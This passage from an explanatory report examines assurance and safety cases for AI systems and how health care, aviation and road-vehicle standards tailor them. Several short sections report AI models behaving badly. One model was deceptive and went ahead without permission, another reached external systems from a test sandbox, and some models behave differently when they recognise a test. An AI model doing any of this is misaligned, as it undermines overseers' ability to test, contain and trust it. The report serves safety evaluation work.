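4. The model fails.
5. The model therefore cannot give an attacker the help in question.

The third step is the weakest, because the model may have failed only because the testers did not find the right approach. Suppose that before the test, specialists think there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability. If testers would uncover a real ability 80% of the time, the model's failure lowers that chance to

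0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 7.9%.

If they would uncover it only 40% of the time, the chance falls to 20%. The testers rarely know which figure is more accurate. A customer with better tools may also later uncover what they missed.

The argument also no longer holds once a newer model passes the tests. The provider then has to argue that safeguards prevent misuse of the ability, or that the model will not use it harmfully. *Safety Cases* (2024) rated sixteen arguments a developer might use on how soon someone could make each one, how much confidence it could give and whether it would work for very powerful systems. No argument got the top rating on all three. These ratings are expert judgements, not experimental results.

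| | Application-level claim | Model-level claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | The deployer | The provider |
| What it covers | Stated harms from one product | One type of harm in any use |
| Main evidence | Hazard analysis and tests of the guards | Tests of the model's abilities and safeguards |
| After a model update | Evidence about independent guards remains valid | Testers have to repeat the tests |
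| Weakest point | Uses and hazards that nobody listed | Abilities that the tests did not reveal |

Neither claim can replace the other. Proof that the model could not help an attacker would not be evidence that it gives sound advice on inspections. The lock on one engine does not stop another customer from misusing the model.

### The templates of January 2026

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 papers on assurance and safety cases, most of them about AI. They found that many claims that a system was "no worse than" another did not define an acceptable difference or establish how safe the comparison system was. Many papers did not specify what would make the evidence good enough, and at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

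Their proposed templates combine three sets of types. The types can overlap, and one safety case may use several.

| Part | Types |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system is safe, or at least as safe as another; it is safe within stated limits; it is safe because it cannot do certain things |
| Argument | Every layer of protection meets its criteria; the system compares well with another; its risk is acceptable; developers found and removed the cause of a failure; controls or missing abilities prevent harm; the system follows recognised standards |
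| Evidence | Tests and user studies; benchmark comparisons; risk models; expert judgement; formal proofs; records from use; analysis of the model's internal workings |

Four patterns show how to combine the types. They cover hazards that testers discover only through evaluation, comparisons with no correct answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on numerical thresholds.

Some of the argument types need more support than their examples suggest. One example is the argument that a system is safe because it follows a safety framework and no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. For a general-purpose model, the second premise is the harder one to establish. Another example is the argument that a diagnostic tool is safe because a similar one has worked in hospitals for two years and only the interface has changed. But a new interface can change how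 doctors use the tool.

Lee and colleagues tried their templates on one pilot system for evaluating government tenders (bids for contracts). Two people normally score each bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4o. No bid has a single correct score, so the claim was that a person and the model together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the system can be adopted safely.

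Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The pattern limits the difference between the two arrangements, which is −0.2 percentage points, but they compare the 2.8% itself with their 5% limit. If the limit applied to the difference, the new arrangement could be inconsistent 8% of the time and still pass. And if the 2.8% is a share of bids, it is five or six bids. Even five out of 200 would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.2%, slightly above the 5% limit.

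Agreement is also a poor measure of fairness. A model that shared the human reviewer's bias against small suppliers would agree with the reviewer more often. Lee and colleagues say they also measured fairness and the quality of the justifications, but they give figures only for inconsistency.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) comes from the University of York group that developed AMLAS. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy. An integrated case connects the technical argument with the social and ethical ones, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, such as attention to context.

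The approach covers the whole system. For the ship's assistant, a team would have to consider the ammonia hazard, who can read the engineer's questions, and whether engineers come to rely on the answers. This would help reveal problems that tests of the model alone would miss. But a provider with thousands of customers has no single system to describe, so the approach suits the engine company better. The provider's claims about the model could then support parts of the company's case.

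*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also turns to established safety-case practice, in order to rethink safety cases for frontier models, the most advanced ones.

### What developers and institutes had published by late 2026

Most developers' published commitments were policies rather than safety cases. A policy describes what a company intends to do, but does not show that any particular model is safe enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, identifies twelve companies with policies for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable.

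Researchers had also published partial safety cases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) bases its argument on a training method in which AI systems debate each other and a judge assesses their arguments. Lee and colleagues list others about controlling AI agents and preventing misuse. These examples help show what evidence a full case would need, but a reviewer should not mistake one for a finished case.

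OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Such a case covers a training run because a model that can use tools may cause harm before release. In August, OpenAI had held back its largest planned run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

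The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises the main rules:

- The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it.
- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
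- The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
- The company has a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the case.

The dissent report is an organised search for defeaters, which few published frameworks require so explicitly. However, the reviewers with veto power all work for OpenAI, and they have no reported numerical limit on risk for deciding when to use it.

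By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. OpenAI had also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a press report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. This shows that test results can stop a release, but OpenAI has not shown that its reviews would catch every unsafe model. thezvi thinks the September rules would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts whether they would be enough.

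OpenAI's leaders proposed that all companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. They left open who would enforce this. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one.

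The company's chief scientist acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures. A model could therefore become more dangerous without passing the threshold, and a regulator could not check this independently.

### Tests that models have outgrown

In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees' use of the model had revealed failures that the company's existing tests did not capture. OpenAI built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole tasks before restoring limited access.

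A test can become far too weak when a model is given longer tasks. Suppose each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including an unwanted action. A set of 500 tests with 20 steps each has a 37% chance of showing no unwanted actions. In use, a single task of 5,000 steps has a 39% chance of including at least one. The real risk may be higher, because a persistent model may repeatedly try different ways around an obstacle.

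Tests of dangerous abilities become outdated as models improve. They support the claim that a model lacks an ability only while the model fails them. Once every new model passes, the tests can no longer show which one is more dangerous, and the provider needs harder tests or a different argument. A reviewer should compare the length and difficulty of the tests with what the model now does in use, and ask when the provider last changed them.

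### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The test conversations then don't represent real use, even if their subjects and wording are realistic. OpenAI's September rules, as 卜 describes them, include tracking whether models change their behaviour in this way.

Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate would normally be 0.1%. But if the model recognised 90% of them as tests, and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in ordinary use, only the other 300 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 1%. If this were true of all 3,000, the tests would set no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use.

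Developers can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized a test as a test, but that reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer, so they may underestimate how often this happens. They can also compare test results with records from real use. If the model behaves worse in real use than in similar tests, the provider should stop using the test score as an estimate of the failure rate until it can explain the difference.

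### Test conditions that were not as assumed

Testers often run a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test.

A failure of this kind can cause harm, so the assurance case needs a safety argument for running the test. The results may also overstate what the model can do alone, because a model with outside access might find help that the testers thought was unavailable.

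OpenAI has concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

A reviewer should require evidence that a test was isolated, such as network records from the test and the results of an independent attempt to get out of the sandbox. If the provider has only a diagram of how the isolation should have worked, the claim remains unverified.

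## How health care, aviation and road vehicles have tailored general frameworks

So far the engine company has had to work out each change to the framework itself. In some sectors, an official body or a standards committee has made such changes for the whole sector. Health care started from AMLAS, European aviation from the EU's general law on AI, and road vehicles from an older standard on hazards that arise without a fault. In each sector, the general version was insufficient because of something specific to the work.

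### The NHS supplement to AMLAS

NHS Digital, which ran computer systems for England's health service until early 2023, wrote *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* for manufacturers who already know AMLAS and will apply the two documents side by side. The guidance does not remove or repeat any part of AMLAS.

The additions mostly follow from how hospitals work. A model is one part of a clinical pathway, the series of steps that takes a patient from first symptoms to treatment. Staff, equipment and information all affect safety, and the manufacturer controls only some of them.

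| AMLAS stage | What NHS Digital adds | Local reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Clinicians help to find hazards and describe the pathway; the manufacturer states the intended use and its limits | Engineers may not know how staff actually work |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements on changing data and on qualities such as explainability | Patients and diseases change, and clinicians have to act on the output |
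| 3. Data | Clinicians review the data, and the team looks for bias under each of the four data properties | Old records reflect past equipment, staff and procedures |
| 4. Model learning | The intended use and limits again, this time for the model itself | Users may extend a model to new tasks |
| 5. Verification | Nothing specific | |
| 6. Deployment | Clinicians test the integration; manufacturer and hospital divide up monitoring and changes | The manufacturer is not always on site |

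At the first stage, NHS Digital lists six ways to look for hazards. One is HAZOP, the guide-word method applied earlier to the engine network. The functional resonance analysis method is another, and it models how people and technology interact. The team must then write safety requirements for the people as well as the software, for example to limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

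The second stage concerns which errors matter most. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have a disease. At one setting, a model detects 99% of them and clears 80% of the healthy patients, so it misses one patient and raises 1,980 false alarms. At another, it detects 90% and clears 95%, so it misses ten and raises 495 false alarms. The first setting may be better if a false alarm leads to a blood test, and the second if it leads to surgery. AMLAS leaves this choice open, and NHS Digital requires a clinical justification for it.

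NHS Digital also warns that a high score may not apply to rare forms of a disease. Suppose 2% of patients with the disease have a rare form. A model that finds 97% of typical cases and none of the rare ones still detects 95% of patients overall. By the earlier arithmetic, the manufacturer would need 59 rare cases without a miss to show that the model misses at most 5% of them. To find that many, it would need records from about 2,950 patients with the disease. NHS Digital gives no minimum number, and it adds nothing to the verification stage, where the manufacturer would normally find this problem.

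NHS Digital uses the term "soft constraints" for qualities that are hard to express as a score, such as trust. AMLAS has a place for requirements other than performance and robustness, so a team can add explainability there without changing the pattern. The team still has to decide what counts as meeting the requirement, and NHS Digital recommends that engineers, clinicians and safety specialists do this together at the start.

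NHS Digital calls it a misconception that records are free of bias if they come from the hospital where the manufacturer will install the model. Those records come from the right patients, but different staff created them over the years, with different equipment and procedures, and the patients changed too.

The guidance does not cover reference diagnoses, which testers treat as correct when they score a model. Suppose a single radiologist provides the reference and overlooks 10% of tumours. A model that finds 95% of the tumours on the radiologist's list and none of the others scores 95%, but it finds only 85.5% of all tumours. A manufacturer can address this under AMLAS's claim about accurate labelling, for example by checking the reference against biopsies, later diagnoses or a panel of radiologists, and reporting how often the panel disagreed.

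NHS Digital also doesn't connect AMLAS with the clinical-safety duties that English law imposes. Two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that install it, require a hazard log, a safety case and a named clinical safety officer. NHS Digital mentions these officers only as people who might decide which clinicians to involve. A team that treats AMLAS as a separate exercise could end up with two different lists of hazards, so it would be safer to take the hazards for AMLAS from the log that the law already requires.

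At deployment, the hospital knows when it changes a laboratory test and the manufacturer knows how the model uses the result, so neither can judge the effect of a change alone. NHS Digital therefore recommends that they agree who monitors the model, who responds if it gets worse and who manages changes to it. If a manufacturer claims it can do all this alone, NHS Digital recommends asking for clear evidence. It also calls for a requirement about data drift, its term for distribution shift, with evidence at the last stage. Its summary table and text refer to different parts of the AMLAS argument for that evidence, so users will have to choose one.

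### European aviation rules

Aviation engineers conventionally write requirements for a function and trace every part of the software back to one of them. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, explains that this fails for machine learning because training produces the details of the model, and nobody can trace those details to the aircraft's requirements. Avoiding machine learning altogether also has a drawback. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that conventional engineering cannot readily solve some problems, such as seeing in poor visibility.

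The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also has to fit its rules to the EU's AI Act, which applies to many industries. Article 108 of the Act amends aviation law so that aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA has worked towards those rules in steps:

| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI Roadmap 2.0 | A plan |
| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance that is not binding |
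| November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposed general rules |
| June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August |
| Planned for 2026 | Second proposal | Would apply the general rules to each area of aviation |

Comments on the November proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Applicants can therefore prepare for these rules but cannot yet show that they comply with them.

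EASA (2026) sorts systems by their relationship with the people who use them. At Level 0, the AI processes information in the background. At Level 1, it assists a person who makes the decision. At Level 2, it can act automatically while a person oversees it, and at Level 3, people have little or no involvement in real time. The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), supervised and unsupervised learning. Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabelled data. The draft that EASA (2026) released in June also covers Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

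EASA uses a declared operating domain to partly make up for the missing link between code and requirements. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the June draft, EASA calls this a "proxy" for traceability. For a camera system that finds runways, the domain might specify daylight, paved runways, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles. Even if an engineer cannot explain an output, they can tell whether the system produced it in conditions the applicant had declared and tested.

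A declared domain is a weaker safeguard than traceability because the system can still be wrong anywhere inside it, so the rest of the argument has to come from data. EASA expects an applicant to explain how it selected, labelled and protected its data, and why they are representative. The tests have to cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions and show that the model handles new inputs and small disturbances. The applicant also has to connect this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment and monitor performance after deployment.

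EASA adds requirements that a purely technical framework would omit. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* link ethical concerns such as unfair bias, privacy and the loss of staff skills to articles of the AI Act on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. Loss of skill is also a safety problem in aviation, because an air traffic controller who rarely resolves conflicts without help may be slower to do so when the system fails.

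For software tools used by approved organisations, EASA bases the need for qualification on how far people rely on the output. If someone checks every output fully and independently, the tool may need no qualification. For example, an airline that used a version of the bearing network on its aircraft might not need to qualify it if mechanics still inspected every bearing on the normal schedule. The airline would have to qualify the network if it skipped inspections whenever there was no warning, because it would then be relying on the output. The ammonia trial reaches this point at its third stage, when crews stop routine inspections.

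### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

EASA's rules leave much of the engineering detail to industry standards. The main one for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and comes from a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE formed in 2019. It covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and air traffic management systems. The two organizations based their August 2025 presentation on the seventh draft, so details may have changed since.

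The committee kept the existing aviation standards and added a process for the part those standards cannot cover. It calls this part the machine-learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers set requirements for the constituent at the system level, as they would for any other part, and the new process applies only within it.

The first issue permits only supervised learning that ends before deployment. It excludes security and human factors, which separate groups are studying, and defers reinforcement learning to a second issue.

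The committee also limited how serious the effects of a failure may be. Aviation engineers assign each airborne function a development assurance level (DAL) from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety. The draft standard covers only functions that the usual hazard assessment places at DAL C or below, or at the corresponding levels for air traffic systems.

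Level C normally applies to failures that regulators class as major. On large aeroplanes, these should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in 10 million for hazardous failures and once in a billion for catastrophic ones. Regulators do not assign such probabilities to software, and the levels determine how thoroughly engineers have to develop and check it, but the figures help explain why the committee stopped at C. To support the limit for major failures by testing alone, a team would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would collect in one year. The same fleet would need 100 years to support the limit for hazardous failures.

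Under EASA's June draft, as mefby describes it, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its level reduced by one, with exceptions for the most serious failures. A function at level B would then drop to C, the highest level that ED-324 covers. The possible harm from a failure would stay the same, so a reviewer should not accept the reduction as evidence that ED-324 is strict enough for that function.

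The committee's presentation also describes a deployed model as ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". For a model that makes some errors, "correct" can only mean that it meets its error limits in the declared domain. If airports installed a new kind of runway light, the model would keep its qualified status, but the evidence for that status would no longer cover the camera's images. EASA's monitoring requirement has to address such changes.

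The committee planned to publish the first issue in June 2026. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. At a EUROCAE (2026) symposium in April 2026, a panel called "The first AI Standard is on its Way" agreed that ED-324 accommodates the adaptive nature of AI. That overstates the scope of the first issue, which excludes models that adapt in service. EUROCAE's (2026) annual report, published in June, still lists the standard as under development.

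Even after publication, EASA's rules and ED-324 will not cover the same subjects. EASA's proposal could apply to a company's unsupervised model, but ED-324 has no process for one. A cockpit assistant would need evidence on human factors from outside the standard. Anyone judging a case based on ED-324 should therefore ask where the evidence for the excluded subjects is.

### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 on the road

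Car engineers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by faults such as a broken sensor or a program error. It did not fully cover an emergency brake whose camera has no fault but cannot see a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's design is inadequate for the situation or when someone misuses the vehicle in a foreseeable way. In this standard's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition.

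Nobody can list everything that happens on public roads, so engineers following ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting how the system is used. They also search for unknown hazards through analysis and driving tests until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Learned components make it harder to find the conditions that cause failures. An engineer can predict that a low sun will dazzle a camera, but a network might miss a person in a pale coat against snow because the training data had few such images. Repairs also differ, since adding a sunshade leaves the rest of the car unchanged, while retraining the network can create new errors.

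ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends both older standards to AI components. The team derives requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle. It manages each data set through its own life cycle, from specification to maintenance, and analyses how errors in the data or the training could lead to unsafe outputs. It then combines this work with tests and measures during operation in an assurance argument. Much of this resembles AMLAS, but carmakers identify the hazards through processes they already use. ISO published the document as a publicly available specification, a form it uses when a subject is urgent and full agreement is not yet possible.

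The hardest step is turning an acceptable level of risk on the road into a score for the model. Suppose a company accepts one serious collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving, and a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 hours. If every complete failure to detect the pedestrian led to a collision, the detector could fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. Now suppose that each encounter lasts 20 camera frames and that the detector scores 95% per frame, missing the pedestrian in the other 5%. That score is not enough to show whether the detector meets the limit. If the misses are unrelated, it will almost never miss the pedestrian in all 20 frames, but if it misses the same people in every frame, it fails in 5% of encounters, which is 500 times the limit.

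The company could instead set its requirement per encounter, but supporting that requirement by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent encounters without a complete miss. This is one form of the mismatch between measured properties and harm in Burton and Herd's table. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti still found similar gaps in 2025, the year after ISO/PAS 8800 appeared.

*Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* argues that imprecise descriptions of the operating domain leave it unclear whether driving data represent real conditions. It proposes FODSE, a partly automated tool that turns each condition into a detailed specification and searches the data for it. Tests on two common data sets gave favourable results. However, finding some images of heavy rain does not show that there are enough, and FODSE relies on AI models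 whose errors someone has to check.

Carmakers also have to track many other documents. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Ground Vehicles* (2026) surveys the technical, operational and regulatory challenges and refers readers to relevant standards from several organisations.

### Which assumptions each sector repaired

The table compares the three sectors on six of the assumptions that general frameworks make.

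| Assumption | Health care | Aviation | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a fixed use | The manufacturer states the use and its limits for the component and the model | The applicant declares an operating domain | The company specifies the function and where it may operate |
| Someone knows the hazards and the acceptable risk | Clinicians join the hazard analysis | The existing hazard assessment applies, and ED-324 stops at DAL C | Engineers search for hazards that need no fault |
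| Data are representative and correctly labelled | The team looks for bias, but has no rule for reference diagnoses | The applicant justifies its selection and labelling | Data sets have their own life cycle |
| Test cases are numerous enough | A warning about rare conditions, with no minimum number | The limit at DAL C avoids the claims that need most cases | The team argues that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable |
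| Conditions stay as tested | A requirement about drift, with shared monitoring | EASA requires monitoring in service | Measures during operation |
| The model does not change | Manufacturer and hospital agree how to manage changes | ED-324 excludes learning in service | The assurance argument has to cover changes after release |

The fourth row is the weakest in every sector. Tailoring can help a team identify which rare cases it needs, or exclude the functions that would need the most of them, but it cannot provide the cases themselves.

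### Sector versions or a common core

In techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, the consultancy Synoptix argues that a standard set of controls cannot account for each model, data set and use, and that organisations struggle to turn principles such as fairness into practical tests. Synoptix sells this kind of expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the three sectors provide some support for its argument. A general framework could require a manufacturer to consult domain experts, but it could not specify that a clinician should review the data, or that a new diagnostic test at the hospital might undermine the model. Law can also require tailoring, as Article 108 did for EASA.

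Tailoring takes considerable work. The joint aviation committee had worked for nearly seven years by its planned publication date, and its first issue covers only one kind of learning. EASA's June draft runs to 239 pages, according to mefby. A supplier that sells one image classifier to hospitals, airlines and carmakers has to describe the same training process three times, using different terms each time.

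Sector versions also make results harder to compare. An aviation engineer can assign a function DAL C, but nobody can convert that level into an NHS requirement or an ISO 21448 target. If engineers in one sector discover that a certain monitor fails in fog, engineers elsewhere may not recognise that the result applies to them.

Some uses do not clearly belong to any sector. Aviation rules cover the flight of a drone that carries blood between hospitals, but a model that decides which delivery is most urgent looks more like health care. Guidance for ships, such as the Bureau Veritas note, applies to the engine network, but that note does not cover the risk of ammonia exposure for an engineer who opens the wrong pipe.

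The health service had to change little of AMLAS, which is the best evidence for a common core. Of the 11 topics in NHS Digital's summary tables, nine refer to a particular part of AMLAS and two apply throughout. None replaces or removes a claim. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has also supported guidance for defence and the car industry, and that teams have applied it in aerospace. People can therefore use the same structure in different sectors, although NHS Digital reports no trial of its supplement.

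Aviation spans airworthiness, air traffic control, drones and airports, which have different hazards. EASA still chose to write general rules first and then adapt them to each area. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that the agency sees the general part as "a flexible and solid foundation for future adaptation". EASA suggests that other countries share questions, terms and expectations about evidence, such as what a system should not be used for and how someone will detect a decline in performance. It does not recommend that they copy its rules unchanged.

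This is probably the right division. Sectors can share the questions, but each has to supply its own hazards, risk limits and legal duties. A useful test for a sector-specific change is whether it depends on a fact about that sector. The ceiling at DAL C does, because it refers to aviation's own scale of harm. Requirements like NHS Digital's on drift belong in the common core, where other sectors would find them, because engines age and ships change their routes just as patients and diseases change.

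The engine company can already borrow from all three sectors. It could adopt the NHS guidance's agreement between manufacturer and user, so that the shipowner has to report a switch to a new lubricating oil. It could also use ISO 21448's search for triggering conditions, because a network can miss damage at low load without having a fault in the usual sense. EASA's rule about reliance would help it decide when the network needs stronger evidence. None of these documents specifies how many missed failures are acceptable on an ammonia ship, so the company still has to settle that with the shipowner, the classification society and the national authority.

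## Writing the tailored case and deciding whether it is enough

The engine company now knows which of a framework's assumptions fail for its network, and it has several possible repairs. It still has to write an assurance case that someone outside the company can check. That reader needs to know which claims lost their support and what replaced it, so a general note that the team "adapted the framework" would not help.

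### Changing one claim at a time

The team goes through the framework's claims in order, checks the assumptions behind each one, and chooses one of six actions.

| Action | When it fits | Engine example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the claim | Every assumption behind it holds | The installed version is the one that the company tested |
| Narrow it | The assumptions hold for only part of the use | "Diesel engines" becomes the types in the test, with the same sensors and loads |
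| Strengthen the evidence | The evidence is of the right kind, but there is too little | The company collects more independent failures |
| Replace the evidence | The usual evidence is out of reach | Tests of an oil-temperature alarm take the place of an explanation of the network |
| Add a claim | The framework overlooks a hazard | False alarms do not expose engineers to ammonia |
| Withdraw it | No realistic evidence would support it | Diesel results apply to ammonia engines |

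Each action can affect the claims above it. If the company withdraws the claim that diesel results apply to ammonia engines, it has no support for a 5% miss rate on those engines or for relying on the network there. The team has to trace the effect upwards to a claim that has other support.

It also writes a short record of each change. The record for the miss rate on diesel engines might look like this:

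| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Original claim | The network misses at most 5% of damage cases |
| Failed assumption | The test cases are independent, but the 60 days came from 12 failures |
| Action | Strengthen the evidence, and do not rely on the claim until then |
| Reason | Twelve failures without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 22% |
| What now keeps the ship safe | The crew's inspections, at their present intervals |
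| Accepted by | The shipowner's technical manager and the classification society |
| Valid until | Anyone changes the inspections, the engine type or the network |

The entry on what now keeps the ship safe is the most useful one for a reviewer. It lists the crew's inspections, so nobody can reduce them later without reopening the record. If it listed the network's test score instead, the record would be circular, because that score is the evidence that proved too weak. Whoever accepts the change should be accountable for the consequences and not profit from the sale.

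### Matching the effort to the risk

A team can also vary how much evidence it collects for each claim. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022, SCSC-153B) explains how, and lists objectives at three levels: the model and its hardware, the checks and fallbacks around it, and the whole vehicle or application.

SCSC-153B keeps all its objectives for less critical systems, whereas some standards let those systems skip some, but it lets the team vary the effort and the amount of evidence. The team assigns a criticality at each of the three levels and justifies how they relate. If the team decides against a technique that could plausibly have added confidence, it records the technique and the reason, which has to be very strong for a highly critical system.

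An appendix illustrates this with two grades. "Basic" is the minimum in almost any circumstances and suits a model whose failure matters little, for instance because a highly reliable subsystem monitors it. "Very High" is a plausible maximum. For the four objectives about data, Basic requires 7 activities and Very High requires 22. The table gives examples.

| Objective | Basic | Very High also includes |
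|---|---|---|
| The data capture the required behaviour | Document how the data relate to the operating domain; check typical samples | Check outliers and rare but important events; explore the data with domain experts |
| The system is protected against distribution shift | Summarise the data so that a shift over many inputs can be detected | Detect single unusual inputs; test the detection method |
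| The team measures performance objectively | Use common measures such as precision, recall or accuracy | Use measures that suit unbalanced data; use an independent data set |
| The team protects against typical errors | Prevent over-fitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data | Prevent data leakage; check that rare events are not under-represented |

The Basic column would be a poor choice for the engine network, even while the network only advises. A team could report 98% accuracy, never check whether days from one engine were in both the training and test sets, and still complete every activity in that column. Checking for this leakage takes a few hours, so it is worth doing at any grade. The Safety Critical Systems Club itself has less confidence in these tables than in the objectives.

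The explanation objective is harder to meet, because even Basic requires that someone can explain the model's behaviour on single inputs, and nobody can do that reliably for an opaque network. The team cannot drop the objective, but SCSC-153B lets the team argue from evidence that an objective needs only superficial coverage. The engine company could argue this for the 5% claim on diesel engines, but not for a claim that diesel results apply to ammonia engines.

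The network's criticality also rises if crews inspect the engines less often, so the company would have to move towards Very High before making inspections less frequent.

### Ways that tailoring goes wrong

A team under pressure to finish may drop the claims that are hardest to support. The engine company might leave out the claim that its labels are accurate, because nobody opened the engines labelled healthy. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the case with the framework's list of claims and asking for the record of each missing claim.

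A weaker measure is harder to spot. If the company treats damaged days as independent cases instead of counting failures, its upper limit on the miss rate falls from 22% to 4.9%, and it appears to meet the requirement without having examined another bearing. A change of measure is a warning sign when it comes after the results and improves them. The reviewer should ask whether the team would have made the same change if it had worsened the results.

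The third error is to narrow the operating domain only on paper. Suppose the case excludes loads below 30%, but the network still gives outputs at every load and nobody tells the ship's engineer about the limit. The engineer is then using the network at loads the case doesn't cover. A real restriction changes something besides the document, for example by making the software show "no assessment" at low load. A reviewer can ask to see that change working on a ship.

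### The confirmation objection

Whoever writes a case usually wants it to succeed, which makes all these errors more likely. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA hazard analysis method, has raised this as an objection to safety cases in general. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would prefer that they look for ways it could be unsafe.

The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which proposes a similar kind of case for ethical claims, quotes the independent Nimrod Review's finding that preparing the safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". The review also found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. The engine company could make a similar mistake if it assumed that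 a network with 60 correct warnings must be sound and wrote the case to match.

In reply, Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), asks authors to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt their case, and to record how they responded. A reviewer can check this record, but an author who wants the case to succeed can choose easy defeaters. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) still lists confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's limitations.

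Others put more weight on the organisation. *Ethical Assurance* cites the safety researchers Sujan and Habli, who are optimistic about safety cases for digital health only if "far-reaching structural changes" accompany them. They also find no conclusive evidence that safety assurance works, partly because the process varies so much between industries. This weakens but does not refute Rushby's claim that assurance cases have helped reduce accidents. The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can fail to expose a hazard, but not whether aircraft would be safer without one.

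In practice, the engine company should have someone else look for the defeaters. That person should gain nothing from the sale and have enough time and access to find a serious problem.

### Stating the hidden step

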